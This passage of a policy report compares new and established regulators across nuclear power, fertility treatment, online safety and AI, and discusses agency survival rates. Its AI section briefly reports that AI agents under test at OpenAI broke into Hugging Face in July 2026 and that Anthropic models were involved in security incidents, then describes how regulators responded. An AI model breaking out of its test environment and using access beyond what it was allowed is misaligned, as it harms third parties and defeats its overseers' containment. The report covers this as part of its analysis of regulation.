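More recent critics have focused on the slow pace of licensing. At the Beaver Valley plant in Pennsylvania, the first reactor received its operating licence six years after its construction permit. The second, which was under construction when the rules changed after Three Mile Island, took 13 years. A later reform combined the permit and the licence, but two new reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia still needed 180 licence amendments during construction.

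However, Longstreth and colleagues point out that reactor orders had slowed before Three Mile Island. A revival planned in the 2000s failed mainly because of cheap gas, a recession and the Fukushima accident. A faster regulator might not have led to many more plants.

Congress passed the ADVANCE Act in 2024 with strong support from both parties. The act cut fees for developers of advanced reactors and required the NRC to revise its mission so that it would not unnecessarily limit nuclear power. In May 2025 President Trump accused the NRC of "throttling nuclear power development" in an executive order that required fixed licensing deadlines and a complete revision of the agency's rules within 18 months.

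More than 25 sets of new rules have followed the order or are in preparation. *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* (Patel, 2026) describes one of them, a 553-page overhaul of reactor licensing. The first major reactor rule under the order became final in October 2026, according to *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (Newsroom America, 2026). The rule lets companies use test results from government demonstration reactors, but they must still prove that a commercial version meets the NRC's requirements.

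In November the NRC announced that its expert advisory committee, whose warning the AEC overrode in 1956, would concentrate on new designs and important safety issues (Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026)). The committee would still review a first-of-a-kind reactor like the one near Detroit, but it may spend less time on familiar designs like the one at Three Mile Island.

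Reviews have become faster. Longstreth and colleagues cite early figures showing 40% shorter review schedules for applications to increase the output of existing reactors. The NRC finished its technical review of a new reactor for the company TerraPower in 18 months, nine months ahead of schedule. That review began in 2024, a year before Trump's order, so the order can't fully explain the faster pace.

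Longstreth and colleagues support faster licensing but worry about the NRC's independence and the number of changes happening at once. The president dismissed an NRC commissioner in 2025, and the White House now reviews the agency's draft rules before the public sees them. The think tank also warns that a start-up close to bankruptcy may take larger risks to finish a demonstration reactor, which makes a careful regulator more important.

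The benefits of faster reviews will be visible long before any loss of safety. Suppose each of 94 American reactors has a one-in-10,000 chance of a serious accident each year. The chance of ten years without one at any reactor is about 91%. If weaker regulation doubled the risk, that chance would still be about 83%, so a decade without a serious accident would be weak evidence that reactors were as safe as before the reforms.

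### Fertility treatment and a decision by Parliament

Fertility treatment raised a moral dispute as well as safety questions. In 1978 a woman in England gave birth to the first baby conceived by in vitro fertilisation (IVF), in which sperm fertilises an egg in a laboratory. The government asked a committee led by the philosopher Mary Warnock to recommend rules. The committee's 1984 report proposed a licensing body and a ban on growing embryos in a laboratory for more than 14 days.

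In 1985 the House of Commons voted by 238 to 66 for a bill to ban embryo research, but the bill ran out of time. In 1990, after a long campaign by scientists and patients, the Commons voted by 364 to 193 to allow research under licence. The resulting law created the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA), which opened in August 1991. It could build on the work of a voluntary body that doctors and research funders had set up in 1985.

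A clinic needs an HFEA licence to create or store embryos. After inspectors visit, a committee can grant the licence, add conditions or refuse it. Researchers need a separate licence for each project and must show that they need to use embryos and that the work serves a purpose listed in the law. Working without a licence is a crime. The 1990 law also barred doctors and embryo researchers from chairing the HFEA and limited them to fewer than half of the other seats.

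Clinics pay most of the HFEA's costs, but it has no duty to help them grow. In 2002 it emerged that a Leeds clinic had fertilised a woman's eggs with the wrong man's sperm, and an official review found weaknesses both at the clinic and in the HFEA's inspections. The HFEA can't control what clinics charge, including for optional treatments with little evidence behind them.

### Mitochondrial donation in Britain and the United States

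Mitochondria are small structures that supply cells with energy. They carry a few genes of their own, which children inherit from their mothers, and faults in these genes can cause fatal disease. In the British treatment, embryologists fertilise the mother's egg and a donor's egg, then move the parents' nuclear DNA into the donor's egg, which has healthy mitochondria. The child inherits more than 99% of its DNA from its parents and the rest from the donor.

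The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA) licensed research on mitochondrial donation at Newcastle in 2005. It began holding expert reviews of the science in 2011 and ran a public consultation in 2012, which found general support. Parliament made the final decision in February 2015, when the Commons approved the treatment by 382 votes to 128 and the Lords by 280 to 48. The HFEA licensed the Newcastle clinic in March 2017 and decided each patient's case separately.

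In July 2025 the Newcastle team reported that, of the 22 women who had begun the procedure, seven had given birth to eight babies and one was still pregnant. Compared with the mother's fertilised egg, the level of faulty mitochondrial DNA was 95% to 100% lower in six babies and 77% to 88% lower in the other two. All eight were developing normally. This is encouraging, but the children were too young to show whether the treatment is safe in the long term.

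Britain's process was careful but slow, with more than eight years between the clinic's licence and the published results. The public learned of the first births in 2023, only after a newspaper made a freedom of information request.

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) claimed authority over such techniques in 2001. In December 2015, Congress attached a condition to the agency's funding that stopped it from considering any application to use embryos with inheritable genetic changes. In February 2016, experts the FDA had consulted concluded that carefully limited trials could be ethical, but the condition prevented the agency from acting on their advice. Congress has repeatedly renewed the condition since then.

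In 2015, some months before the ban, a New York team used a related technique to create an embryo and transferred it to the mother in Mexico. She gave birth in April 2016. British regulators could follow patients from the start, while the FDA had no approved trial to supervise.

The HFEA was about 20 years old when it consulted the public on mitochondrial donation, so this was an established body taking on a new technology, not a new institution doing better than an old one. Australia also used an established body. After its parliament legalised the treatment in 2022, a committee that already licensed embryo research took charge, and it issued the first licence, for research and training, in 2025. The FDA had more staff and experience than either body but was not allowed to use them for this treatment.

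### What separates the successes from the failures?

The nuclear cases come close to holding age constant.

| Regulator | Age | Who promoted nuclear power? | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| AEC | 10 | The regulator itself | Approved a reactor despite its experts' doubts |
| NRC | 4 | A separate agency | Had put licensing ahead of safety before Three Mile Island |
| Japan's old agency | 10 | Its parent ministry | Did not enforce the checks it had requested |
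| Japan's new authority | 12 | A separate ministry | Refused a reactor over a possible fault |

Two regulators with ties to promotion failed when they were ten years old, while Japan's new authority, which had no such ties, refused a reactor when it was twelve. This supports separating promotion from regulation, but the Japanese authority was also created after a disaster that made leniency politically dangerous. The NRC was separate from promotion for four years before Three Mile Island and changed relatively little in that time, then became much stricter after the accident. Separation probably makes it easier for a regulator to be strict, but it may not be enough without public pressure.

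Both the NRC and Japan's new authority inherited staff from their predecessors, but the Japanese body moved away from its predecessor's approach more quickly. Its restrictions on staff returning to the economy ministry may have helped, though the shock of Fukushima is at least as plausible an explanation. Replacing all the inherited staff would have been risky, because few people outside the old organisations knew how to inspect a reactor.

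In fertility treatment, the regulators' mandates made the decisive difference. British and Australian regulators could license mitochondrial donation because their parliaments had already legalized it, leaving the regulators to decide who could offer it and under what conditions. In the United States, Congress obstructed the FDA by attaching a condition to its budget, and the same condition would have obstructed a new fertility regulator.

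## How fast do new bodies start work, and how long do they last?

Britain's fertility regulator already had inspectors, committees and licensing procedures it could use when Parliament legalised mitochondrial donation. A new body would have had to hire the inspectors and set up the rest first. But an established regulator that takes on a new technology still has to wait for a law, hire specialists and write rules. Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, took almost two years to issue its first online safety fine after the law passed. The newly founded Consumer Financial Protection Bureau took about as long to bring its first case.

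New bodies are also more likely than established ones to be closed. In the United States, the risk seems to peak within about five years of founding, when a regulator is only starting to become competent.

### From a law to a first penalty

| Step | What a new body has to do | What an established body can skip |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Wait for the law that creates it | Nothing, unless its old powers already cover the problem |
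| Leadership | Find a board and a chief executive | Most of it |
| Budget | Win its first funding | Some of it, if it can draw on existing income |
| Hiring | Recruit everyone | Some managers and support staff, but few specialists |
| Information | Learn which firms it oversees and how they work | Little, if the industry is new to it |
| Rules | Draft them, consult and publish | Little, though its staff have done it before |
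| First enforcement | Design a procedure, then investigate | The design of the procedure |

An established regulator saves the most time when its existing powers cover the problem, as when the SEC charged a bitcoin fraudster in 2013 without waiting for a new law. Ofcom had no such powers over most online services. The National Audit Office's *Preparedness for online safety regulation* (2023) describes how Ofcom prepared to regulate them.

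The British government confirmed in December 2020 that Ofcom would regulate online safety, almost three years before the law passed. The Treasury let Ofcom keep money from radio spectrum licences to pay for its preparations. By March 2023 Ofcom had finished 24 research projects and had 346 people working on online safety, including recruits from Google, Meta, children's charities and the police.

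Even so, Ofcom had to expand its staff of almost 960 by more than a third to do the new work. In 2021–22, 44% of its hires were for support roles. It also needed five new computer systems and an office in Manchester.

Some of Ofcom's experience did carry over. It had regulated video-sharing platforms since 2020, and in its first year of doing so it learned that it needed closer contact with companies. It therefore set up a team to supervise the 20 or so largest and riskiest online services. But video-sharing is a closely related technology, and a regulator of telephones alone might not have learned the same lesson.

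Starting early also meant that Ofcom had to prepare for a law that kept changing. Ministers added duties on fraudulent advertising and pornography, and removed duties on content that was legal but harmful to adults. Ofcom's estimate of the staff it needed rose from almost 350 to more than 450. According to the National Audit Office, Ofcom worried that recruits would lose interest or leave if Parliament took much longer to pass the law.

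A government can give a new body a similar head start. Parliament did this for Ofcom, creating it through a short law in 2002 so that it could prepare before a longer law in 2003 gave it most of its powers. So the time saved in online safety came partly from early funding and planning, which a new body could also have had.

### Online safety in Australia and Britain

Australia's parliament created a dedicated body, the Children's eSafety Commissioner, in 2015. It extended the office's work to adults in 2017 and gave it much broader powers in 2021.

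| | Australia: eSafety Commissioner | United Kingdom: Ofcom |
|---|---|---|
| Government commits to act | September 2013 | April 2019 |
| First online safety law passes | March 2015 | October 2023 |
| Regulator starts work under that law | July 2015 | January 2024 |
| Early staff | A few dozen | 346 by March 2023 |
| Early cost | A$10 million over four years, including school programmes | £56 million by March 2023, with a forecast of £169 million by March 2025 |
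| First fine for an online platform | October 2023: A$610,500 for X | October 2025: £20,000 for 4chan |

The Australian office opened about three months after its law passed and took complaints immediately. In Britain, companies' first safety duties became enforceable in March 2025, 17 months after the law passed. But the two laws gave the regulators very different jobs. The 2015 Australian law mainly let the commissioner order large social media services to remove material that bullied an Australian child. An office can begin this work with a complaints form and a few investigators.

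Ofcom regulates the systems that companies use to reduce illegal content and protect children, but it can't order a company to remove an individual post. It expected the law to cover more than 100,000 services, most of them abroad, and had to produce more than 40 codes, guides and other documents. Ofcom set out its measures on illegal content in December 2024, four months before the legal deadline, according to its *Annual Report and Accounts 2024/25*. A new body would have had to write the same documents, probably with less experienced staff.

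Australia's broader 2021 law makes a better comparison. The commissioner first fined a platform about 27 months after that law received final approval, while Ofcom took just under 24 months. The commissioner's office was six years old when its law passed and Ofcom was about 20, so the difference in age seems to have mattered little. But Ofcom looks much faster when measured from a later starting point. It issued its fine seven months after its first codes became enforceable, while the commissioner took almost 21 months from the day the Australian law took effect.

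Each regulator's first fine against a platform was for failing to answer its questions. X had not fully explained to the Australian commissioner how it dealt with child sexual abuse material, and 4chan had not given Ofcom its assessment of the risks from illegal content or details of its revenue (Ofcom (2025)). A missing answer is much easier to prove than an inadequate safety system, so the date of the first fine is weak evidence of how soon a regulator can enforce its more difficult rules.

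Counting fines also leaves out some of what regulators achieve. In its early years, the Australian commissioner could usually get companies to remove material by asking. In Britain, two file-sharing services started automatically detecting known images of child abuse after Ofcom investigated them, and four others blocked British users.

The Australian commissioner is also less new than it appears. The office took over a complaints service and an education programme from the country's communications regulator, which also supplied its staff. It resembles the Special Competitive Studies Project's option of a new office inside an existing agency. This arrangement probably helped it open quickly on a small budget. Its basic funding did not rise from A$10.3 million to A$42.5 million a year until 2023, eight years after it was founded.

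Ofcom had expected to start charging companies under Britain's online safety regime in 2024–25, but the first charging year is 2026–27, according to Digital Watch's *Ofcom closes initial online safety fees notification window*. It reports a likely fee of 0.02% to 0.03% of relevant revenue, or £200,000 to £300,000 for a company with £1 billion. Ofcom could keep using its spectrum income while it waited, but a new body that depended on fees would have needed another source of money for two more years.

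Collecting fines has been harder than issuing them. By October 2026, Ofcom had issued 31 online safety fines to 11 companies, worth more than £7 million in total. Only two companies had paid, and their £135,000 was less than 2% of the total. Griffiths (2026), a letter to a parliamentary committee from Ofcom's head of online safety, explains that most of the early cases involved small services based abroad. Being older or more experienced doesn't help a regulator reach a foreign company's assets. Ofcom also can't ask a court to block a service solely for not paying a fine. X, a much larger company, challenged its Australian fine in court.

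### What reorganisation costs

Governments often create a body by moving people out of existing ones, and the cost is easy to overlook. In its 2010 review, *Reorganising Central Government*, the National Audit Office counted more than 90 reorganisations of British central government between May 2005 and June 2009. It surveyed 51 of them and estimated that they cost £780 million in total, or about £15 million each. Bodies outside the main departments accounted for about 85% of the cost. The office couldn't establish whether the benefits justified the cost, because departments had rarely planned how to measure the benefits.

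*Making and Breaking Whitehall Departments* (2010), by Anne White and Patrick Dunleavy, estimated that a new department costs about £15 million in its first year and found that disruption could last for two years. The Institute for Government, which co-published the study, estimated in 2019 that lost productivity while staff adjusted could cost up to £34 million.

Lost productivity quickly becomes expensive, though it doesn't appear in any budget. Suppose a new department has 2,000 staff who cost £60,000 a year each. If they get 20% less done for a year while they learn new systems and reporting lines, the department loses £24 million worth of work. Britain's Department for Innovation, Universities and Skills opened in June 2007 and closed in June 2009, so it may have spent most of those two years adjusting.

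These figures mainly describe transfers and mergers. A small body that recruits from outside disrupts fewer people, although it has to build more from scratch. An established regulator that takes on the work also has to do some reorganising. Ofcom, for example, restructured in 2020 and created a separate online safety group in 2023.

Closing a body costs money too. Carpenter and Lewis (2004), in *Political Learning from Rare Events*, list severance pay, relocation help for staff, and favours to win over the body's supporters. The work usually continues elsewhere. When Republicans wanted to abolish the US Department of Energy in the 1990s, its secretary, Hazel O'Leary, cited an official study which found that an earlier plan would save only $3.5 million. O'Leary was defending her own department, but other research also finds that closures rarely save as much as promised.

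### The chance of closing in the next year

Researchers describe an organisation's risk of closure with a hazard rate, the chance that a body that is still open will close in the next year. Suppose the hazard is 10% and 100 bodies open together. About ten close in the first year, leaving 90. About nine of those close in the second year, leaving 81. If the hazard *h* stays the same, the share that survives for *t* years is

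(1 − *h*)^*t*,

which is about 35% after ten years.

Greasley and Hanretty (2014), in *Credibility and Agency Termination Under Parliamentarism*, studied 723 British public bodies between 1985 and 2008. They recorded 420 closures over 5,713 agency-years (one agency-year is one body open for one year), an average closure rate of 7.4% a year. At that rate, 47% of new bodies would survive for ten years. But almost half of these agency-years come from advisory committees, which close more often than bodies with substantial staff and powers, so the average overstates the risk of closure for a typical regulator.

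The table compares this study with three American ones. The studies by Lewis and by Carpenter and Lewis used largely the same agencies, founded from 1946 onwards, so their results do not independently confirm each other. Boin and colleagues studied the 63 organisations from the early New Deal.

| Study | Design | Politics | Age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lewis | Agencies created by law had about half the risk of those created by executive action | A president from the party opposed to the founder's raised the risk by about 67% | Did not estimate how risk changed with age |
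| Carpenter and Lewis | Agencies created by law had about a third of the risk of those created by presidential order | Risk was over 60% higher when one party held the presidency and Congress | Risk started low, peaked at about five years, then fell |
| Greasley and Hanretty | Regulators had about half the risk of bodies that represented citizens or users | Right-wing governments generally closed more bodies, but a change of government made no difference | Half of the closures came by age ten |
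| Boin and colleagues | Independence and a governing board raised the risk at first and lowered it later | Democrats, who had founded the bodies, carried out 83% of the closures | 54% closed within about 12 years |

### Why the risk might peak early

Carpenter and Lewis theorized that politicians wait to see how an agency performs before deciding whether to close it. In their theory, politicians learn mostly from rare events, such as a scandal or an accident, and hesitate to close an agency because they can't easily bring it back. People used to assume instead that an agency was in most danger right after it opened and became safer every year as it gained supporters.

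In one model, politicians track how much more damage an agency's failures have done than an average agency would have done in the same time. They close the agency when this excess is greater than the cost of closure plus a margin for the value of waiting to learn more.

Suppose that all failures are equally serious, an average agency has one every five years, and politicians close an agency when its score reaches three. An agency with four failures in its first five years, when the average is one, scores 4 − 1 = 3 and closes. Few agencies could fail that often in their first year, so the early risk is low. By age 20, most of the failure-prone agencies have already closed.

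The data fit this account fairly well, but they don't show clearly when the risk of closing peaked. Estimates for individual years imply that an agency was about twice as likely to close in its fifth year as in its first, but a difference that large would arise by chance about one time in ten. The risk was also about as high in the second year as in the fifth. The evidence that the risk fell later is stronger, since the risk was clearly lower in the ninth and tenth years than in the fifth.

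A falling hazard doesn't necessarily mean that agencies become less likely to close as they age. Suppose a government founds 50 fragile agencies, each with a 20% chance of closing every year, and 50 robust ones with a 2% chance. The average hazard is 11% at first. After ten years, about five fragile agencies and 41 robust ones remain, and the average hazard is about 4%, even though no individual agency's chance of closing has changed. An established regulator may therefore be a safer choice because its survival suggests it is one of the robust ones, even if age itself offers no protection.

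A new body's survival seems to depend partly on government finances, which it can't control. Carpenter and Lewis found that US agencies were less likely to close when the federal deficit was large, perhaps because closure costs money in the short run. In Britain, Greasley and Hanretty found that high government debt increased the risk of closure for bodies in their third to seventh years, but not for younger or older ones.

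### Can founders protect a new body?

In the American studies, creating an agency by law is the clearest way to protect it from abolition. A president can cancel an executive order alone but needs Congress to repeal a law. But founders may pass laws for the agencies they care about most, and those agencies might have lasted longer anyway.

Legal protection matters less when opponents control the whole government. Lewis found that an agency's risk of termination more than tripled when one party controlled the presidency and Congress at its founding and the other party later controlled both. A founder who wants an agency to last therefore needs some support from both parties.

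Democrats closed so many of the New Deal bodies their own party had created that partisan revenge can't explain most of the closures. Some bodies had provided emergency relief and were no longer needed once unemployment fell. Others may have worked badly.

The same study, by Boin and colleagues, casts doubt on whether independence protects new bodies. Its estimates imply that an independent organisation had about three times the risk of termination of a similar dependent one in its second year, but only about a fifth of the risk in its twentieth. Independence began to lower the risk after about five and a half years. A plausible reason is that a young independent body has no parent department to defend it and has not yet won supporters of its own.

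These estimates are less reliable than they look. The study has 1,854 observations because it counts each year of each organisation separately, but only 47 organisations closed, and its fullest model estimates 20 effects from those closures. The idea that independence helps only later is worth taking seriously, but the multiples and the turning point could easily be wrong.

Greasley and Hanretty found no pattern of new British governments closing public bodies created by their predecessors, even though a government can usually get a law through Parliament without the opposition's support. They suggest that each party may hold back so that the other will do the same, or that public bodies adapt enough to satisfy new ministers.

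The Food Standards Agency's history shows why ministers might hesitate to abolish or shrink a new body. Britain founded the agency in 2000, after a series of food scares had destroyed confidence in an agriculture ministry that both promoted farming and regulated food safety. After the 2010 election, newspapers reported that the new government might abolish it. Ministers kept the agency but moved some of its work on labelling and authenticity to their own departments. In 2013, after investigators found horse meat in products sold as beef, the National Audit Office and the chair of a parliamentary committee linked the scandal to those changes.

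### What people do when they expect a closure

The expectation of closure can weaken a regulator long before anyone closes it. Suppose a specialist could learn a skill that is useful only at one regulator. Learning it takes effort worth 4 units, and it brings a benefit of 1 unit at the end of each year the regulator survives. If the hazard is *h* and the specialist cares equally about every year, the expected benefit is

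(1 − *h*) + (1 − *h*)² + … = (1 − *h*)/*h*.

Learning the skill brings a specialist a benefit of about 13 units if the hazard is 7%, which makes it well worth learning, but only 3 units if the hazard is 25%, which is too little to justify the effort.

Firms and allies face similar choices. A company might delay an expensive safety system if it expects the regulator to disappear, and a charity might not train its staff to gather evidence for the regulator. With less skilled employees, less cooperative firms and fewer defenders, the regulator performs worse, which gives politicians a reason to close it. One of two identical regulators could therefore outlast the other just because people expected it to.

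None of the four survival studies measured how staff or firms behaved, so the size of this effect is unknown. Ofcom worried about losing recruits during the delays to its law, which is consistent with the effect, but Ofcom's own survival was never in doubt. Greasley and Hanretty point out that a regulator's reputation belongs to a particular, named organisation, so people reserve judgment about its replacement even if the policy stays the same. Giving an existing body a new name and mission, as the British and US governments did with their AI institutes in 2025, could have a milder version of the same effect.

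A short life can help protect a regulator from capture, but it also discourages honest people from investing in the regulator's work. Boin and colleagues suggest that a sunset clause, which sets a closing date in advance, may also lead staff to work harder to prove that their organisation deserves to continue, while critics may leave it alone because they expect it to close anyway.

Sunset clauses did not reliably end the New Deal bodies. The 11 organisations with one lasted about 22 years on average, compared with 30 for the rest, and the study found no statistically significant effect on survival. If firms expect legislators to extend a regulator's life, a sunset clause will do little to prevent capture.

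## How have new AI bodies and established regulators performed so far?

Most government bodies founded for AI are less than four years old, so it is too early to know how many will last or how they will change. So far, governments have mostly left the power to punish with established regulators and given new institutes the job of testing the most capable AI models.

### Who governs AI in twenty jurisdictions

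The broadest evidence comes from Schwab and colleagues, who mapped 101 laws, guidelines, strategies and bills on general-purpose AI. The mapping covers 19 national jurisdictions and the European Union as of 30 July 2026, but not the United States or China. The documents named 144 governing bodies.

| | Bodies | With full enforcement powers |
|---|---|---|
| Created for AI | 31 | 4 (13%) |
| Older than their AI work | 113 | 65 (58%) |

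The mapping reports that 48% of all bodies have full powers, and the figure for older bodies is calculated from that share. Most young bodies never received any powers, so the gap does not mean that they use them badly. The four exceptions are the EU's AI Office, two bodies in the United Arab Emirates, and a Kenyan commissioner's office that exists only in a bill.

Schwab and colleagues count nine of the 144 as dedicated AI regulators. That count is generous, because five of the nine (in Britain, Canada, Germany, India and Australia) are AI safety institutes. These government bodies test and study advanced AI models but usually have no power to penalise the developers. Eleven jurisdictions have an institute of this kind or something similar, but only the EU's AI Office can act on what it finds.

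Like the institutes, the rules are weak. The mapping found 136 provisions on testing AI or checking companies' claims about it, but only six were in binding law, and 90 let organisations assess themselves. Governments have also banned some uses of AI without asking their institutes to look for breaches. When a document names an independent monitor, the monitor is usually an older body, such as a court, a police force or a ministry that buys AI systems.

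These counts have several limits. The researchers recorded the powers each body has on paper, not its staff, budget or whether it has used those powers. They listed a body only if one of the 101 documents named it, so they may have missed some active regulators. They excluded defence and national security, and chose jurisdictions to cover a wide range of places, not to form a representative sample. An AI model helped extract about 80% of the provisions, and a researcher checked each one against the original text.

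Companies may also follow guidance that is not legally binding. Japan has no binding law on general-purpose AI, but a Japanese expert said that companies understand a ministry's guidance to mean "obey". Chile's consumer agency recommended that companies be open about their use of AI. Businesses resisted at first, but chatbots on Chilean shopping sites now identify themselves as AI.

### Why financial guidance carries weight

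Five of the documents came from the financial sector. They contain 5.5% of the collection's provisions (21 of 382) but 27% of the recommendations that the researchers classed as enforceable (15 of 55).

This result follows partly from the definition, because the researchers classed a "should" as enforceable if the body that issued it had enforcement powers. A recommendation from a bank supervisor therefore counts as enforceable even if the supervisor never acts on it, while the same recommendation from an AI safety institute does not.

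Still, financial guidance deserves serious attention because a financial regulator already licenses the firms it writes to and is in regular contact with them. A bank that ignores the AI guidance from the Central Bank of the United Arab Emirates risks its licence. India's financial document contributed none of the 15 enforceable recommendations because it came from an advisory committee rather than the supervisor.

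Some of these regulators have adapted old procedures to new problems. For example, Israel's anti-money-laundering authority has told firms to report suspicions involving deepfakes or other generative AI. Firms send these reports through the channel they already use for suspicious payments.

But existing procedures may not cover every new kind of harm. Suppose a bank's AI model gives thousands of customers bad advice without leaking data, interrupting a service or making a suspicious payment. The rules for reporting those three events would not apply, even if the customers lost a lot of money. Financial regulators also have power over the bank that uses a model, not over the company that built it. Across all sectors, the mapping found only four sector-specific provisions on testing a model itself, and none was enforceable.

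### Two evaluators of the same age

Britain and the United States both announced an AI safety institute in November 2023. The institutes had the same job, and neither could fine anyone. In late 2024 they jointly tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI and published the results. Age can't explain why the institutes were very different two years after they were announced.

| | UK AI Security Institute | US Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence |
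|---|---|---|
| Parent body | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | Commerce Department |
| Annual budget | £66 million | $10 million |
| Published tests | Still appearing in October 2026 | Stopped in 2026 |
| Changes of name | 2025 | 2025 and 2026 |

Britain's AI Security Institute says it has more than 100 technical staff. It also has priority access to publicly funded computing worth more than £1.5 billion, and some companies let it test models before release. This is unusual for a young public body. At a similar age, most of the electricity regulators in the 28-country study had brought little measurable benefit.

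The AI Security Institute started testing in the month it opened but took two years to publish an overview of the results, the *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025). The report found that AI performance in some areas was doubling every eight months. The UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* (2025) presents the report as a way to build public trust.

The AI Security Institute's more recent work is more specific. On 26 October 2026 it published two studies of AI models for biology. One found that removing dangerous material from the training data of a freely downloadable protein model made the model safer, but that further training could undo this. A regulator could use a result like this to decide which safeguards to require, though Britain has no regulator with that power over model developers.

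Britain's AI Security Institute has no founding statute, so ministers can change its task without asking Parliament. In February 2025 they changed its name from the AI Safety Institute and moved its focus towards crime and national security. It would no longer concentrate on bias or freedom of speech. A statute might have made this change slower and more public, though a government with a majority could still have made it.

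The institute has kept its political support, however. In October 2026 the government promised it another £120 million, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. That is almost twice its annual budget. The money is part of a wider package that also aims to spread the benefits of AI and help British AI firms grow (HM Treasury, *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI*, 2026).

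The American centre has had much less support. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026), an Associated Press report, puts its budget at about an eighth of the British institute's. At October's exchange rate, £66 million is about $89 million, so the ratio is closer to a ninth. In April 2026 the centre hired a director and fired him within days. His successor resigned after a few months, and in November the head of the centre's parent institute was also its acting director.

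The centre published a critical evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek in 2025. *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that by June 2026 the administration had told the centre to stop publishing reports on what leading models can do. In August members of Congress began asking why. OpenAI had already asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support.

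Two former officials told the Associated Press that the administration had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear the White House could soften or suppress findings that embarrass technology companies. Others think being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and money. The officials spoke anonymously and the White House didn't answer specific questions about the centre, so it isn't clear how much this arrangement affects its work.

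Open Magazine's *Trump Announces 'Super Intelligence Force' to Coordinate US AI Policy* (2026) describes an executive order that told the government to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The centre's latest name, its third in three years, comes from that order.

### An older agency takes over some of the testing

As the new American centre went quiet, the government gave a related job to the National Security Agency (NSA), founded in 1952. A June 2026 executive order created a classified process for measuring how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) explains that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. Participating companies then give the government access to those models for up to 30 days before "trusted partners", such as critical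 infrastructure operators, receive them.

The NSA already has experts in breaking into computer systems, secure buildings and access to secret intelligence, which a young civilian institute would struggle to match. The process also took shape quickly. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the White House had finished the framework by early August, about two months after the order.

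But outsiders can't judge how good the framework is. The White House had not published it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). The non-profit Protect Democracy Project sued for the documents and reached an agreement with the government that month. The administration then declined to hand over key documents anyway, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

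Some secrecy is reasonable, because a published test of hacking skill could help attackers, and developers could train their models to pass it. But this doesn't explain why the government hasn't published its criteria for trusted partners. The Federation of American Scientists also objects that nobody outside the process can catch the NSA's mistakes, because the same official writes and applies the standard. The NSA, the established agency, probably has more capacity than the new centre, but it has given the public less reason to trust its decisions.

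### Several responses to the same incidents

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic's models were also involved in security incidents during testing. Regulators in several places learned of similar problems at about the same time, which allows a rough comparison of how quickly they responded.

| Institution | Founded | Response by early December 2026 |
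|---|---|---|
| US Federal Trade Commission | 1914 | Confirmed in October that it had subpoenaed both companies |
| State of California | – | Sued OpenAI on 16 November |
| EU AI Office | 2024 | Formal investigations reportedly planned for December |

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) could investigate AI safety without a new law because it already had authority over unfair or deceptive business practices in most industries. This authority lets it examine whether a company's safeguards matched its promises to customers. The FTC began its investigation in the summer, and Axios's *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026) reports that it later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives as well as documents. Anthropic has said the investigation could be costly and could force it to change how it designs its models.

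The FTC's powers are broad but don't fit the problem exactly. No federal law specifies how developers must test an agent or keep it isolated from the internet. If a company were careless but deceived no one, the FTC would have to show that the company's conduct was unfair to consumers.

California sued OpenAI four months after the break-in. The Los Angeles Times reported that the state accuses the company of endangering the public by building AI without proper safeguards and considers the attack a foreseeable result. A judgment could set a precedent for other companies but may take years.

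In 2025, California passed the first US state law aimed at developers of the most advanced AI models. Large developers must publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and report critical safety incidents. Incident reports go to the state's existing Office of Emergency Services instead of a new body.

The EU's AI Office is the new institution with the strongest powers over model developers. It is part of the European Commission and had more than 125 staff in 2025. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand information from developers, test their models, restrict sales and order a model off the market. It can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

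These powers took effect only weeks after the July incidents, which explains part of the delay. By mid-October the Commission had reportedly asked both companies how they contain and test their models. On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both as soon as that month, according to Reuters. Some lawyers argue that the law's exemption for research covers these tests. If a court agreed, the AI Office could be unable to use its strong powers in this case.

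Other gaps in the law may slow the office down. Developers of the riskiest models must report serious incidents "without undue delay", but the law sets no deadline in days, so proving that a report was late will be harder. The most detailed instructions are in a code of practice, and a company that hasn't signed it can try to comply in other ways.

Schwab and colleagues cite a researcher who thinks the office has too few resources for its job and that companies may therefore end up taking the lead in applying the code. The office has hired METR, an independent evaluator, to help with its methods for judging whether people could lose control of a model. Hiring outside evaluators adds expertise quickly, but there are few of them and they often depend on companies for access too.

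South Korea is the only other place in the mapping that imposes binding duties of this kind on model developers across the whole economy. It relies on its science ministry, an established body that also promotes the Korean AI industry. The ministry promised not to fine companies for at least the first year. Korea's rules also cover fewer models than the EU's. For example, a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ calculations is above the EU's threshold for extra duties but below Korea's threshold of 10²⁶.

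As of early December, none of these actions over the July incidents had led to a fine or a judgment. The FTC moved before the AI Office, but a gap of a few weeks between an information demand and a formal investigation is weak evidence of which is the better regulator. Established bodies could use their general powers immediately, whereas the AI Office had to wait for its powers. However, the AI Office can demand changes to a model without first showing that the developer deceived or harmed a consumer.

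New York combines the two approaches. Its law on advanced AI creates a new office inside the Department of Financial Services, an established regulator formed in 2011 by merging the state's banking and insurance departments. Large developers will have to file a statement with this office before operating in the state. The office can use the department's lawyers and its experience supervising companies, but bank examiners don't know how to test an AI model. The law takes effect in January 2027, so it is too early to judge the results.

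### Spain's new agency and its neighbours

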